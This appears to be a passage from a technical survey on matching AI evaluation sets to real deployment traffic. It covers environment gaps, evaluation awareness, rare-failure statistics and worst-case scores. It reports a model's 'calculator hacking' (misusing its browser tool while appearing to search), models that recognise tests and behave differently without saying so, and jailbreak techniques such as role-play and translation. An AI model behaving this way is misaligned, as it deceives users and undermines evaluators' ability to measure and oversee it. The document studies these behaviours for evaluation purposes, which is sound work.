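The broadband assistant answered 840 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and its weighted score is 69%. The square root is √(840 × 0.31² + 160 × 0.69²) = 12.5, and multiplying by σ gives 94. With 1,000 logged questions, the noise would add an error of about 9 percentage points, which would make the correction useless. The error would be about 0.9 points with 10,000 logged questions and 0.09 points with 100,000.

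This amount of noise protects a single question. To protect a customer who asked up to ten questions, the company would need to add ten times as much noise or count only one question per customer. The second option changes the unit from questions to customers, so people who ask often would no longer count for more.

After adding the noise, *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (2025) subtracts a fixed threshold from each count and replaces negative results with zero. With a threshold of 15, an item with 100 votes would keep about 85, while an item with 10 would usually end up with none. This would harm an evaluation by shifting the weights towards common requests and removing many rare ones. Publishing the noisy counts unchanged, even if some are negative, is better for estimating an average score because the errors then tend to cancel.

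Counts don't show how close the matches are, so the lab could also set a maximum distance and separately count the inputs whose matches are farther away than that. Outsiders would then know what share of traffic the evaluation set fails to cover.

They would still have to trust the counts. A lab could try several embeddings or time periods and publish the weights that made its own models look best. It could reduce this suspicion by announcing the embedding and dates before anyone scored the evaluation set, and letting an independent auditor recompute the counts from the logs. To help outsiders in a different way, Sheahan and Carroll propose that labs check public datasets of consenting users' conversations against their own private traffic. Outsiders could then run any model on real conversations, with some idea of how far to trust the results.

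## What matching the inputs cannot correct

Even perfect weights correct only the mix of inputs. A test can also differ from real use in its surroundings, and condition 4 requires that these differences not change the score.

### The same questions in a different environment

Until now, *x* has included everything the model receives. In this section, *x* is only the user's request and conversation, and *e* is the environment. The environment includes the developer's system prompt, the tools, the state of outside systems such as databases, and any signs, apart from the user's words, that the model is being tested. The expected score is then *s*(*x*, *e*).

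Suppose the broadband assistant has to look up a customer's account to answer a billing question. The lookup always works in the sandbox, but in the live product it fails a quarter of the time, and the assistant then gives a wrong answer. The company has weighted its test questions so that their mix exactly matches that of traffic.

| Kind of question | Share of weighted test set | Share of traffic | Correct in sandbox | Correct in live product |
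|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 30% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Billing | 70% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| **Average** | | | 69% | 58.5% |

The weighted score is too high by

Σ *Q*(*x*) [*s*(*x*, test) − *s*(*x*, live)] = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 percentage points.

This formula contains no weights, so better weights cannot reduce the error. The evaluation set has no billing questions with *e* = live, so computing a density ratio for those questions would require dividing by zero. Optimal transport would still produce weights, but it would pair each live question with the same question in the sandbox and copy the sandbox score. An embedding of the question alone would put the two at distance zero, so the match would wrongly appear perfect.

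The company could correct the error by varying the environment during testing. If it made the lookup fail in some test runs, it would learn that the assistant gets 60% of billing questions right when the lookup works and none when it fails. Weighting the runs so that failed lookups make up a quarter of the total, as they do in the live product, would give the correct 45%. But the company would have to know that lookups fail in the live product, and how often.

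It could also measure the whole gap without knowing the cause. It would run its current assistant in the sandbox on logged questions, compare the score with that of the assistant's live answers, and subtract the difference from a new assistant's sandbox score. This works only if the live environment lowers both assistants' scores by the same amount. The score of a new assistant that retried failed lookups would drop less.

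### How much error came from the environment

OpenAI's deployment simulation allows a similar comparison, because Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment as well as on GPT-5.2's older ones. The forecast error for each kind of misbehaviour is then the product of two factors:

forecast / real rate = (simulated rate on older conversations / simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own) × (simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own / real rate).

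The first factor measures the effect of using older conversations. The second compares the same model on the same kind of traffic, so apart from chance, it measures the effect of the environment.

Most of the largest errors came from the second factor, the environment. With a perfect environment, the older conversations would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold. The largest actual error was 21-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error. It occurred for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while appearing to search the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. In 200,000 replies, these rates correspond to about 3 cases and 70, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

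The forecast also got the direction of change wrong. It predicted a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled. Yet the same method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. A simulation can therefore be realistic enough to reveal a behaviour but not to measure how common it is.

Williams and colleagues generated the simulated replies with different software from the live product's. They suspect this caused most of the environment error, and they have since fixed the mismatch. OpenAI considers the result good news because developers can usually improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. The result is less encouraging for evaluators using an ordinary benchmark, because the benchmark's environment is probably further from the live product than OpenAI's was.

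The two factors can also cancel. Suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000, the older conversations double the estimate, and the environment halves it. The forecast is then 20, which is right by luck. If the evaluator matched the conversations perfectly but left the environment alone, the forecast would fall to 10, so better matching can make a forecast worse.

### Imitating an agent's tools

Evaluators often can't recreate the files and websites an agent originally worked with, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they want to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, for which they had complete copies of the code.

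They gave the imitating model four aids:

- the original session, so that it could repeat the real response to an identical command, including failures such as a lost connection;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of commands and responses from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the beginning of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Reproducing failures may be especially important, because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, and a sandbox in which every tool works would not reveal this.

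The judge was demanding, since Williams and colleagues had alternately improved its instructions and the imitator's over eight rounds. But condition 4 requires equal scores, not realism. A judge could overlook a small flaw that changes what the agent does, or notice one that doesn't. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 repeated its own staff sessions with imitated tools. OpenAI reports that the misbehaviour rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars".

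Most benchmarks have no original session for an imitator to copy. Even in a replay, the original helps less once the new model takes a different path. Long tasks also give the imitator more chances to make a mistake, since an agent may make hundreds of tool calls. If one response in 1,000 were wrong enough to change the outcome, about 26% of tasks with 300 calls would contain at least one such response.

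### Recognising a test

Williams and colleagues also examined evaluation awareness. They collected runs in which GPT-5.2 answered real users, responded to replayed conversations, or took conventional tests, then had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify each run as real use or a test. They used other monitors to check the model's written reasoning for two signs of awareness: explicit statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend), and what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario.

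| Source of the runs | Classified as a test when asked | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
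| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, a private question set | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |
| MonorepoBench, a private coding test | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

The first column measures an ability, while the other two measure what the model brings up on its own. These can differ greatly. The detector identified nearly every AIME run as a test, but the model reasoned about grading in only 1.5% of them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both could distinguish tests from real use when asked.

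Some of the contrast in the first column may reflect differences in the kind of task. Several of the tests involved agents writing code, while the real traffic came from ChatGPT and excluded OpenAI's coding agent. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) included both chats and agent sessions among its 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. It measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The twelve models scored between 76% and 89%, where guessing would score 50%.

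GPT-5.2's detector relied mainly on obvious features of the text, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A model that reacts only to such features will react the same way when a real user sends the same text. The features are then part of *x*, so matching the inputs could in principle correct for them.

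In practice, the evaluation set may contain almost no runs that look like real use, which leaves little to reweight. The detector classified only 4 of the 360 OpenAI-Proof QA runs as real use, compared with about 95% of real traffic. To match traffic on this one feature, those 4 runs would need 95% of the total weight, which would reduce the effective sample size from 360 to about 4.5. The alternative is to rewrite the prompts, but after Xiong and colleagues did this, their probe still classified nearly three quarters of the rewritten prompts as tests.

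A model that is only responding to a prompt's format can also be mistaken for one that is aware of being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models. With ordinary chat transcripts, the best model scored 71% on the same kind of measure. With prompts in which a benchmark-like format was no longer a reliable sign of a test, the best score fell to 62%, and some models that had done well before did no better than guessing.

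Replaying real conversations avoids most signs of a test, but the text still carries traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 looked more like real use to every model they tried than conversations with five other models did. The differences between the original models remained even after a new model rewrote up to nine of the final messages. This matters more for an outside evaluator who uses another company's model to replay ChatGPT conversations than for OpenAI, which replays conversations with the next model in the same series.

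### Behaving differently because of a test

Recognising a test affects the score only if the model then behaves differently. Researchers have trained models to do this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one with a marker behaviour that becomes more frequent when the system prompt mentions an evaluation. Telling the model that the situation was not an evaluation reduced the behaviour almost to zero. Mentioning deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

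A model can also change its behaviour without mentioning the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in test-like situations. They then replaced the parts of one model's reasoning that mentioned a test. No detectable mention remained, but the model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points.

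*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports an internal signal that separated test prompts from real ones in six ordinary open models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The strength of the signal was only weakly correlated with whether a response showed such a sign, with correlations below 0.19. An evaluator therefore can't discard the runs that mention a test and assume that the rest are unaffected.

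These studies show that such a change is possible and hard to see, but not how often ordinary models behave differently. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, with and without a sentence about the situation. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. The average difference between these two conditions was only 1 percentage point, so both sentences may simply have made the models more careful, rather than the first making them behave well for the grader.

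The averages hide large differences between models. One of the two sentences lowered one model's compliance by 44 points, and describing the situation as hypothetical raised another model's by 30. Most of the changes, though, were too small to distinguish from chance. The results also may not carry over to a model that infers from the format that it is being tested, rather than being told.

Other experiments change the model's internal activity and keep the prompt the same. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. Hobbhahn also describes how Anthropic suppressed features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that tests can understate misbehaviour, but suppressing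 a feature for suspicious content might also make a model less wary of bad requests in general.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied a similar intervention to two models and did not find the increase in self-preservation expected if the models had been feigning good behaviour. Xiong and colleagues found that deception fell when they rewrote prompts to look less like tests, although the rewriting often changed the task as well. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the model and the behaviour.

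AI companies and outside evaluators draw different conclusions about the newest models. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 can largely distinguish evaluations from real use internally, but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. According to Transformer, a news site about AI, the outside evaluator Apollo Research said that GPT-6 Astra's low misbehaviour rates in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model so often recognised the tests. Heidari and colleagues mention an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

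Such caution makes most sense for rare misbehaviour. A modest change in behaviour may move an average accuracy score by only a point or two, but it can hide a rare failure completely. Suppose a model recognises 99% of test items as tests and never misbehaves on those, but misbehaves on 1% of the inputs it treats as real. In a 1,000-item test, it would treat only 10 items as real, so there is about a 90% chance that the evaluator would see no misbehaviour, even though about one reply in 100 would be bad in deployment.

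### When answers change later inputs

In a conversation, the model's answers affect what the user writes next, so the distribution *Q* depends on the model.

Suppose the broadband company's old assistant answers 70% of customers' first questions correctly, and every customer who gets a wrong answer asks one follow-up question. In the logs, 100 conversations contain 100 first questions and 30 follow-ups. A new assistant answers 90% of first questions and 40% of follow-ups correctly. If the company matches its evaluation set perfectly to the old logs, it forecasts a score of (90 + 12) / 130 = 78%. After release, there are only 10 follow-ups per 100 conversations, and the real score is (90 + 4) / 110 = 85%. The forecast is too low because the old logs include extra follow-ups caused by the old assistant's mistakes.

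A simulation could avoid this by having another language model play the user and continue the conversation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, though they give no figures. One possible reason is that successive models in the same series answer so similarly that users' next messages hardly change. Simulated users also behave differently from real ones, as Mehri and colleagues found, so each extra turn may add as much error as it removes. And with errors as large as 21-fold from the environment, a small gain from better follow-ups would be hard to detect.

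The result comes from chats, and feedback may matter more for agents. An agent that deletes the wrong file early in a task must then work without it, even if the user never sends another message. Benchmarks with a working sandbox can reproduce this feedback better than a replay of one reply. They reproduce users' reactions less well when the test fixes every message in advance, as in the three-part coding tasks of Slinko and colleagues.

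Users also adapt over longer periods. OpenAI notes that a new model's abilities can change what people ask for. If the broadband assistant becomes able to change a customer's plan, customers will start asking it to, and no earlier log will contain a successful request of that kind. The company could first release the assistant to a small share of customers and use their conversations as a new reference sample. This sample would include the new assistant's effect on its users, though by then some customers would already have experienced its mistakes.

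## Whether average traffic is the right target

An average over traffic counts each kind of request in proportion to how often users send it. This suits an evaluator who wants to forecast how a model will do in ordinary use. But people also use benchmarks to compare models at the limit of their ability and to find rare failures that would cause serious harm. Matching the evaluation set to traffic can make it worse for both purposes, because users seldom send the most informative requests.

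Williams and colleagues present their deployment simulation as a forecasting tool and still consider conventional evaluations crucial for stress-testing models in situations that rarely arise in traffic. Results on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts predicted changes in misbehaviour rates poorly, but the prompts may still be a good stress test.

A forecast can also mislead if it is a single average. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony, which is high when a model does about equally well across a benchmark's subject areas and no area dominates. They computed it for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models, then removed very similar items so that crowded areas counted for less. Average accuracy stayed fairly stable on benchmarks with high Harmony but shifted substantially on those with low Harmony, such as the medical benchmark PubMedQA.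 An evaluator could use Harmony to judge whether weighting is worthwhile, because changing the areas' weights does not change the average of a model that does equally well in every area. Harmony does not measure how the model does on requests that the benchmark lacks.

### Comparing models on hard tasks

Suppose 99% of the broadband company's questions are easy, and two candidate assistants each answer 98% of them correctly. On the other 1%, one assistant gets 70% right and the other 30%. Their averages on traffic are 97.7% and 97.3%. The company would have to test each assistant on about 12,000 random questions to detect this 0.4-point gap. It would need only about a dozen hard questions to tell which assistant is better at them.

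The 0.4-point gap is the right measure of the difference between the assistants if the company cares only about today's customers, but a test matched to traffic won't show which assistant could take on harder work.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, argue that the most informative items are those a model passes about half the time. They use the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the probability of passing an item is

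*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability)).

In this model, the information one attempt gives about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when *p* is 0.98, so an attempt at the easier item gives about a thirteenth as much information.

Wang and colleagues find suitable items by combining simple requests with features that make them harder, such as a length limit or a role-playing frame, until the model passes about half the time. Nine reference models answer each item 40 times, which puts all the items on a common difficulty scale, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different items. Weighting such a test towards traffic would undo the selection, because most of the weight would go to items that nearly every model passes.

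### How much a clean result proves

A test for rare failures often finds none. Kaur works out how much a clean result of this kind should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose there are two hypotheses: the model gives a harmful output to a share *p* of prompts, or it is safer and does so half as often. If the prompts are independent trials, the probability of no harmful output in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n* under the first hypothesis and (1 − *p*/2)^*n* under the second. By Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the safer hypothesis by

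[(1 − *p*/2) / (1 − *p*)]^*n*.

Setting this equal to 2 and solving for *n* gives the number of clean prompts that doubles the odds:

*n* = ln 2 / ln[(1 − *p*/2) / (1 − *p*)] ≈ 1.39 / *p*.

At a harm rate of 1%, this is 138 prompts. An evaluator who is limited to 100,000 prompts cannot double the odds if *p* is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

Doubling the odds is a modest standard. It raises the probability of the safer hypothesis from 50% to only 67%, and a model that fits that hypothesis still gives a harmful output to one prompt in 200. Kaur derives the standard from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Starting from even odds, a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a result that multiplies the odds by 100.

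| Harm rate under the less safe hypothesis | Clean prompts to double the odds | To multiply them by 10 | To multiply them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight safety test sets that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts. That is enough for every standard in the first row of the table but only for the weakest one in the second row.

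By the same reasoning, a test that finds a failure can still favour the safer hypothesis. If *p* is 1% and a test of 520 prompts produces exactly one harmful output, the result favours that hypothesis by about 7 to 1, because the less safe model would be expected to produce about five. However, a single reproducible failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, while a clean result on random prompts is almost no evidence about whether it can.

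All of these numbers are for independent prompts. Benchmarks often include many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *r* is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the evaluator needs about 260 prompts instead of 138. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation.

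Evaluation awareness can make a model's results on different prompts more dependent on each other. If the model identifies the evaluation as a test and behaves carefully throughout, all its results reflect that one judgment. Adding prompts then gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests, but little more information about how it behaves outside them.

An expert who tries 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last response, has likewise run one trial rather than 100. But that one trial can provide strong evidence. Suppose the expert's method would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A random test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to give the same evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The evaluator can estimate the 90% by using the method on a model known to be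 unsafe, though Kaur says almost no laboratory reports this figure.

### Oversampling with known weights

Kaur's limit depends on how often the test prompts cause harm, so an evaluator can get around it by testing where failures are more common. The evaluator can still make a forecast for real traffic if they know how much weight to give each part of the sample.

Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and essentially all of these failures come from a risky 0.1% of traffic, such as conversations that a filter flags as mentioning dangerous chemicals. A random sample of a million conversations would contain 0.1 failures on average, so the evaluator would probably see none. Within the risky part, however, the failure rate is one in 10,000. If the evaluator draws 500,000 conversations from that part and 500,000 from the rest, the risky half should contain about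 50 failures. The overall rate is then

0.001 × 50 / 500,000 = 1 in 10 million.

With 50 failures, the standard error is about 14% of the estimate. A random sample would need 500 million conversations to match that precision. The evaluator still has to run the filter over about 500 million logged conversations to find enough risky ones, but needs to run and grade the new model on only a million. The evaluator can also use the same million conversations to estimate the average score, with an effective sample size of about 500,000.

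These weights are safer than fitted ones because they don't depend on an embedding or on a classifier's estimate of the density ratio. The evaluator calculates them from each part's share of the logs and the number of conversations sampled from that part. The sampled conversations are also real and drawn at random within each part, so on average they are as difficult as the ones they represent, whereas a benchmark's prompts may be easier or harder.

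Even with an inaccurate filter, the estimate is right on average as long as the evaluator also samples from the rest of traffic. But a bad filter can make the estimate much less reliable. Suppose 40% of the failures occur in conversations that the filter considers safe. The evaluator would see about 30 failures in the risky half and, about 98% of the time, none in the other half. The estimated rate would then be 0.6 in 10 million, which is 40% too low. The other 2% of the time, a failure would turn up in the supposedly safe half and be weighted so heavily that the estimate would be about 20 times too high. These errors cancel on average over many repetitions, but an evaluator who runs the test only once would get one of these wrong estimates.

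The evaluator can't rule out this problem from the sample. Even with no failures in 500,000 conversations from the supposedly safe part, the failure rate there could be as high as 6 in a million at 95% confidence, which is 60 times the rate the evaluator set out to measure. The evaluator therefore needs other evidence that nearly all failures come from the risky part, such as past incidents or an understanding of what causes the failure.

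Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling as a future improvement to deployment simulation, but add that it could still miss failures that depend on a new ability of the model.

A failure can also be rare because a model seldom gives the harmful answer, even to a risky prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes queries that produced harmful outputs only after 10,000 or more attempts. Its method generates answers with a second, less safe model and weights them to estimate how often the original model would give them. These weights are also known in principle, since each model assigns a probability to every answer, but they can be very uneven. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) instead samples from the original model and puts more of the sampling effort into partly written answers that seem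 likely to lead to the rare event. It describes research on rare events in language models as still at an early stage.

### Users who adapt to the model

Known weights describe how users behaved in the past, but people who want a harmful answer change their requests in response to the model. Suppose that 90% of logged attacks use role-playing and 10% use translation into another language. A new model gives harmful answers to 1% of the role-playing attacks and 40% of the translated ones. Its failure rate, weighted by the logs, is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. If all the attackers switch to translation after release because it works better, the rate rises to 40%.

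An average over requests also doesn't reflect the effect of repeated attempts. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, but the average success rate per request would still be about 1%.

When the future mix of groups is unknown, an evaluator can report the worst score over a range of possible mixes. If any mix is possible, the worst score is that of the worst group, because an average cannot be lower than all of its parts. In the example, that group's failure rate is 40%.

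Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, applied this idea to people's choices between pairs of answers on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Their method recommends a set of models, each with a probability of being used, chosen so that no other model would beat the mixture on average. With all the votes pooled, it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a probability of 100%. When they divided the votes into four groups by prompt language and maximised the lowest win rate in any group, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell to 36% because it was noticeably weaker in some languages. The rest went to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

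This approach protects only against changes in the mix of groups that someone has already defined. It does not cover new kinds of request.

### Worst-case scores over a Wasserstein ball

Unlike reweighting, optimal transport can include requests that nobody has sent yet, provided they are not too far from real ones. The evaluator considers all distributions within a Wasserstein distance δ of the reference sample, a set called a Wasserstein ball, and finds the one on which the model does worst.

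Searching through all possible distributions sounds hopeless, but Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved that under mild conditions it reduces to a search over one number. Let *Q* be the reference distribution and *f*(*y*) the model's failure rate on input *y*. The highest average failure rate in the ball equals

the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λδ + Σ *Q*(*x*) max over *y* of [*f*(*y*) − λ*c*(*x*, *y*)] }.

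The number λ is a penalty per unit of transport. For a given λ, each input *x* moves to the *y* that gives the largest increase in failure rate after subtracting the penalty. The resulting bound can't be less than the true worst case, because reaching any distribution in the ball takes at most δ of transport. The penalty therefore subtracts at most λδ, and what remains can't exceed the sum of the best net gains. The harder part of the proof shows that the two sides are equal at the best λ. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) gives an independent proof and the conditions under which a worst-case distribution exists.

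If each input either causes a failure or does not, the failure rate rises most when the inputs closest to a failure are moved first, until the total distance allowed is used up. Suppose a reference sample has ten inputs and the total distance allowed is 10δ. One input already causes a failure. Four others are at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 from the nearest input that causes one, and the remaining five are at least 1 away.

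| δ | Inputs moved | Worst-case failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10% |
| 0.01 | the one at 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.03 | those at 0.1 and 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.06 | those at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.11 | those at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | 50% |

The formula gives the same results. For δ = 0.03 and λ = 4, the first term is 0.12. The input that already fails contributes 1 to the sum, the inputs at distances 0.1 and 0.2 contribute 0.6 and 0.2, and the others stay where they are and contribute nothing. The average over all the inputs is 0.18, so the total is 0.30, or 30%.

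The ball limits only the average distance that traffic moves, so a small share of it can move a long way. If a failure is at distance 1 from ordinary requests and δ is 0.03, the worst-case distribution can place 3% of all traffic there, even if real users would cause that failure only once in 10 million conversations. The score is therefore a poor forecast for rare failures, and is mainly useful as a warning that a failure lies close to what users already ask.

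An alternative limits how far each input can move. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), the worst case is then what an adversary could achieve by changing every input separately within that limit. With a limit of 0.2, three of the ten inputs in the example could cause a failure, so the worst-case failure rate is 30%. This better describes attackers who rephrase their own requests. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) similarly measures a model's worst performance across different phrasings of the same query.

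The evaluator also has to choose δ. Seegmiller and Preum found that user prompts drift after release, so one option is to set δ to the distance between the traffic of successive months. But in a high-dimensional embedding, even two samples from the same month are far apart, so a δ based on the raw distance would be too pessimistic. The evaluator would have to compare the distance between months with the distance between samples from a single month.

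### Worst-case tests of language models

Computing the worst case requires finding the most damaging input near each real one. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives an algorithm for the rest of the computation, and its running time is proportional to the sample size if a method for this search is available. For language models, the search is the hard part, for the same reasons that prompts are hard to move. An incomplete search misses failures, so it makes the model look safer than it is.

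Liu, Li and colleagues come closest to applying the idea in *Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, though they work in reverse. They choose a failure rate and find the smallest change in the inputs that would produce it. The larger the change needed, the more stable the model. The change can combine rewording inputs with reweighting them, and the evaluator sets how much each counts toward the size of the change. They took the general approach from *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024).

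The study tested eight early open models, including versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, on 1,000 general questions, and most of them on 330 forbidden requests. A language model rewrote each input into several harder versions, and GPT-4 checked that each version still asked the same question. The search covered only these rewrites.

The models' ranking changed with the chosen failure rate and with the relative penalties for rewording and reweighting. An evaluator who wanted a single ranking would therefore have to justify those settings. The published formula for the rewording penalty also has a problem. It multiplies by the cosine similarity of the two texts, which is highest when they are identical, so it penalizes a close paraphrase more than a distant one of the same length. Liu and colleagues describe the quantity as a distance, so this may be only a notation error.

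*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses Wasserstein distance to train models that cope better with changes in users' preferences. Lin and colleagues' bound on omitted-variable bias also gives a worst-case score, but without a Wasserstein ball. Apparently nobody has published a worst-case score over a Wasserstein ball around a deployed model's logged traffic.

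Such a calculation could be useful even if the failure rate it produced were too pessimistic to report. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) treats the worst-case distribution as a source of new examples, generated by a transport map that moves ordinary inputs to damaging ones nearby. An evaluator could add the resulting prompts to a stress test after checking that real users could plausibly send them.
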